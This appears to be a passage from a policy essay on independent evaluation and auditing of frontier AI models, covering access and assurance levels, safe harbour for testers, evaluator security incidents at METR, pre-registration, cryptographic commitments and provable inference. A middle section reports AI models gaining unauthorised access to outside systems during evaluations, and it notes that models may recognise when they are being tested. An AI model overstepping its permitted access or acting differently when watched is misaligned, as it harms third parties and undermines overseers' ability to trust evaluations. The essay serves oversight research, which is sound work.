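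New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office will oversee their compliance. In both states, officials depend on the company's account of its own tests. The risk of a penalty for false statements gives companies a reason to be honest, but officials who can't run the model will find it hard to tell when an assessment is wrong.

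### Grading the evidence behind an evaluation

Since "appropriate" access can mean almost anything, two papers of January 2026 proposed scales that would tell readers how much an evaluator had to work with. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (AL):

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
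| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Information here includes training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. The time allowed for testing also matters. According to the paper, it ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days.

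Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to three phrases in the Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Their reading does not bind the AI Office. Under it, black-box access with minimal information counts as "best practice", so a company could offer the lowest level and still claim to follow the Code. The company would also usually have to judge how big an advance its model is before any outsider had tested it. A company that underestimated its model would give evaluators too little access to discover the mistake.

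Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit should give its readers. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL):

| Level | Evidence the auditors need | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Enough to assess a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
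| AAL-3 | Independent checks of more of the company's claims, systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scales measure different things. An evaluator could have white-box access to a model at AL3 and still not know whether the company uses a different version internally. METR's November assessment of Anthropic does not fit any of Charnock's levels, because METR saw extensive internal information but apparently did not run the unreleased models. Readers would learn more from a report that stated its level on both scales than from the phrase "independently evaluated".

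For the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic dropped such a check partway through METR's assessment. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state what would make a finding out of date, and to withdraw it automatically when that happens. For example, an audit of a model's safeguards might lapse when the company changes its filters. Companies could publish a redacted report, while their boards and, in some cases, regulators received the full text. To stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, they recommend standard contract terms and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms.

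### Legal protection for people who test without permission

Many outsiders test models through ordinary accounts, and a company can treat their work as a breach of its terms of use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting problems. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would not suspend those researchers' accounts. The second matters because a researcher who is never sued can still lose months of work when a company suspends their account.

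US law has not adopted the proposal. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting this kind of AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside testers. Brundage and colleagues were still asking for "targeted safe harbors" in January 2026, on condition that testers follow established practice and remain liable for real harm.

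Europe's Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test or publish in good faith. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public, and must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A firm limit is useful because OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors also let it request delays. However, the Code's promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, which would leave out a student who finds a serious flaw with an ordinary account.

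### The costs of wider access

Theft of weights would do the most lasting damage. A company can cancel an account or fix a leaking server, but it can't recall a copied model, and whoever has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send evaluators copies of dangerous models, but a weaker reason not to let them work on the company's own computers.

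Even without the weights, access can reveal trade secrets, such as a model's width. It can also reveal raw reasoning that rivals could use to train their own models. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on knowledge without meaning to. A non-disclosure agreement can stop evaluators from describing a training method to a rival, but they will still remember which methods worked.

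Evaluators also often need versions of a model with weaker safeguards, which raises the risk of misuse. The incidents of summer 2026 show that accidents can be dangerous too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced this to a configuration error in a third party's test environment, where the models ran without their cybersecurity safeguards. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also exceeded the intended limits in tests by two outside partners.

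These cases justify strict rules for anyone who runs such tests, including AI companies. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI itself ran, so keeping tests inside the company would not have prevented it.

Supporting evaluators also takes staff time, because engineers have to set up access, answer questions and check what information leaves the company, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person and standard procedures, so that companies don't have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. They conclude that companies can probably manage both the security risks and the staff demands with methods that other industries already use. After they wrote this, METR had two security incidents, although it had invested in such methods.

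### METR as a target

METR (2026) said in February that it protected information by sorting it into six levels of confidentiality and limiting who could see the most sensitive material. In March, someone stole one of its API keys.

According to METR (2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI tool had written much of the server's software, and a bug silently switched off the server's login requirement. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

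METR was slow to notice because heavy use looked normal. Its evaluations often use a lot of computing power and produce spurious error messages, and METR received no unusual bill because free credits covered the usage. The key gave access only to public models.

The second incident could have been more serious. In May 2026 METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weak points, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. During the same period, a bug in METR's public website made it possible to query a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only material about public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive outputs from non-public ones.

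The hackers probed the faulty service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data. METR paid a reward to an independent security researcher who found and reported the flaw. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added monitoring for unusual API use.

Companies can fairly cite these incidents to show that evaluators attract attackers and that even careful evaluators make mistakes. But the losses were limited because METR had divided its data by sensitivity and accessed models through keys it could cancel. Losing a copy of the weights from the same personal server would have been far more serious. The incidents are therefore a stronger argument for giving evaluators remote access with strict limits than for giving them less information. By publishing its account, METR also helps other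 evaluators avoid the same mistakes, though it first showed the account to several AI companies and made minor changes to the wording.

### Random draws and registered attempts

Outsiders can also learn more from the access they already have if the developer controls less of the selection. The simplest way is to draw the sample themselves. OpenAI released prompts and summaries for only ten of its October 2026 proofs. An outside mathematician could have drawn 60 of the 372 problems at random and asked for the complete records. If none showed undisclosed human help, the share of results with such help would probably be below 5%. Ten records chosen by the company can't support such an estimate.

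A random draw stops the developer from choosing the most flattering cases, but the developer can still leave failures off the list before the draw or edit a record afterwards. If the outsider draws new questions for the model instead of old records, the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

Registration addresses unreported failures. Before running a test, the developer tells an independent registry which model it will use, which tasks it will run, how many times it will run them and how it will score the results. Readers then know how many runs the results should cover, and they can see when a registered test has no published result.

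Medicine has tried advance registration on a large scale. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register trials and name that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but it is so large that some of the earlier successes probably came from the freedom to choose an outcome afterwards.

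AI tests are easier to rehearse than drug trials. A developer could run a test privately 50 times, find a setup that works and then register the 51st attempt. To prevent this, outsiders can keep the questions secret until the developer has registered, though this works only once for each set of questions.

### Fixing records before anyone asks for them

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a record without showing it to anyone. The developer calculates

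c = H(m, r)

where m is the record, r is a long random number and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The developer publishes c and keeps m and r. If it later reveals them, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is c. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different record that gives the same c. The random number matters because an outsider could otherwise guess a short record, such as a test score from 0 to 100, by trying every possibility.

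One commitment can cover a large archive. The developer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. To show later that a particular record was in an archive of a million, the developer needs to supply about 20 other hashes. With a common 32-byte hash function, these total about 640 bytes.

IBM agreed to something similar in 1997, when it said it would seal Deep Blue's printouts. If it had published a hash of the logs after each game, Kasparov could later have confirmed that the logs on IBM's website were the originals. But a commitment protects only against later changes, not against entries that were false or missing from the start.

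Commitments work well with random sampling. The company commits to its complete list of runs before the auditor draws the sample, so the company can't alter the records it knows the auditor will read. To look for missing runs, the auditor can compare the list with something harder to hide, such as the total computing time used.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the idea to a possible international agreement. Developers would commit to every checkpoint, together with its intermediate training data, and give the commitments to at least one independent body. An investigator who later obtained a checkpoint could confirm that it was the one the developer had originally recorded. Until then, the independent body would hold nothing a thief could use to run the model.

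### Running tests on weights that nobody can copy

Evaluators can also send analysis code to the company, which checks that the code won't leak secrets, runs it on its own computers and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access would work this way. The evaluators choose the measurements, including ones the company would not have published, and can retrain a copy of the model to look for hidden abilities.

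Limiting how much data can leave the system protects the weights. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights and evaluators can export one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take 1,000 days. Test scores and short answers would still fit easily within the limit.

The company can still refuse to run a piece of code, and it still decides which model to load. A public list of refused requests would help with the first problem, since readers could at least see how often the company refused. A cryptographic commitment to the weights would help with the second.

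A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer designed to keep its contents hidden, even from the machine's owner. It lets the evaluator keep the test questions secret while the company keeps its weights secret, so each side needs to trust the other less. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. For example, all parties using secure enclaves still had to be online at the same time.

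### Proving which model gave an answer

An evaluator who tests a closed model through an API usually can't confirm that customers get the same model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove they do. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The proof is zero-knowledge, which means someone can check it without learning the weights.

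Anthropic and its academic partners tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights that uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
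| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Sending a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 21 seconds on a single processor thread |
| Computing cost compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Because each proof takes so much computing, no company will prove every answer it gives to customers, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in 100 would add roughly 70% to the computing needed to run the model normally. An auditor who received 300 valid proofs for randomly chosen answers could conclude that another model had probably produced fewer than 1% of all the provider's answers. Checking the 300 proofs on one processor thread would take less than two hours.

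The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. The model must also produce exactly the same answer in ordinary use as in the proof system, but small rounding differences between programs can prevent this.

FlashProve's security argument also has gaps. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol works, but Pogorelec reports that this proof does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people have to check this by hand. The program that generates FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there should not let a false proof pass a correct checker, but it could leak information about the weights.

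Even a perfect proof doesn't show how many attempts the developer made, so a developer could attach one to its only success in 300 attempts. The proof also identifies the model only by its commitment, so an evaluator has to test that model before customers can learn anything about its safety. Customers could then check that an answer came from the model METR had tested, for example, which no test of a closed model's outputs can establish.

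People who can run the model themselves can use less demanding checks. In *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's activations along with its answer, and a checker with the weights recomputes the fingerprint. It is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for 1,024 tokens, less than a thousandth of the size of a FlashProve proof. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, instead try to reduce the work of verification by reusing methods that hide a user's prompt from the provider. The public could not use TopLoc's check on a closed model, but the Commission could demand the weights under its new regulation and compare the fingerprints on its own computers.
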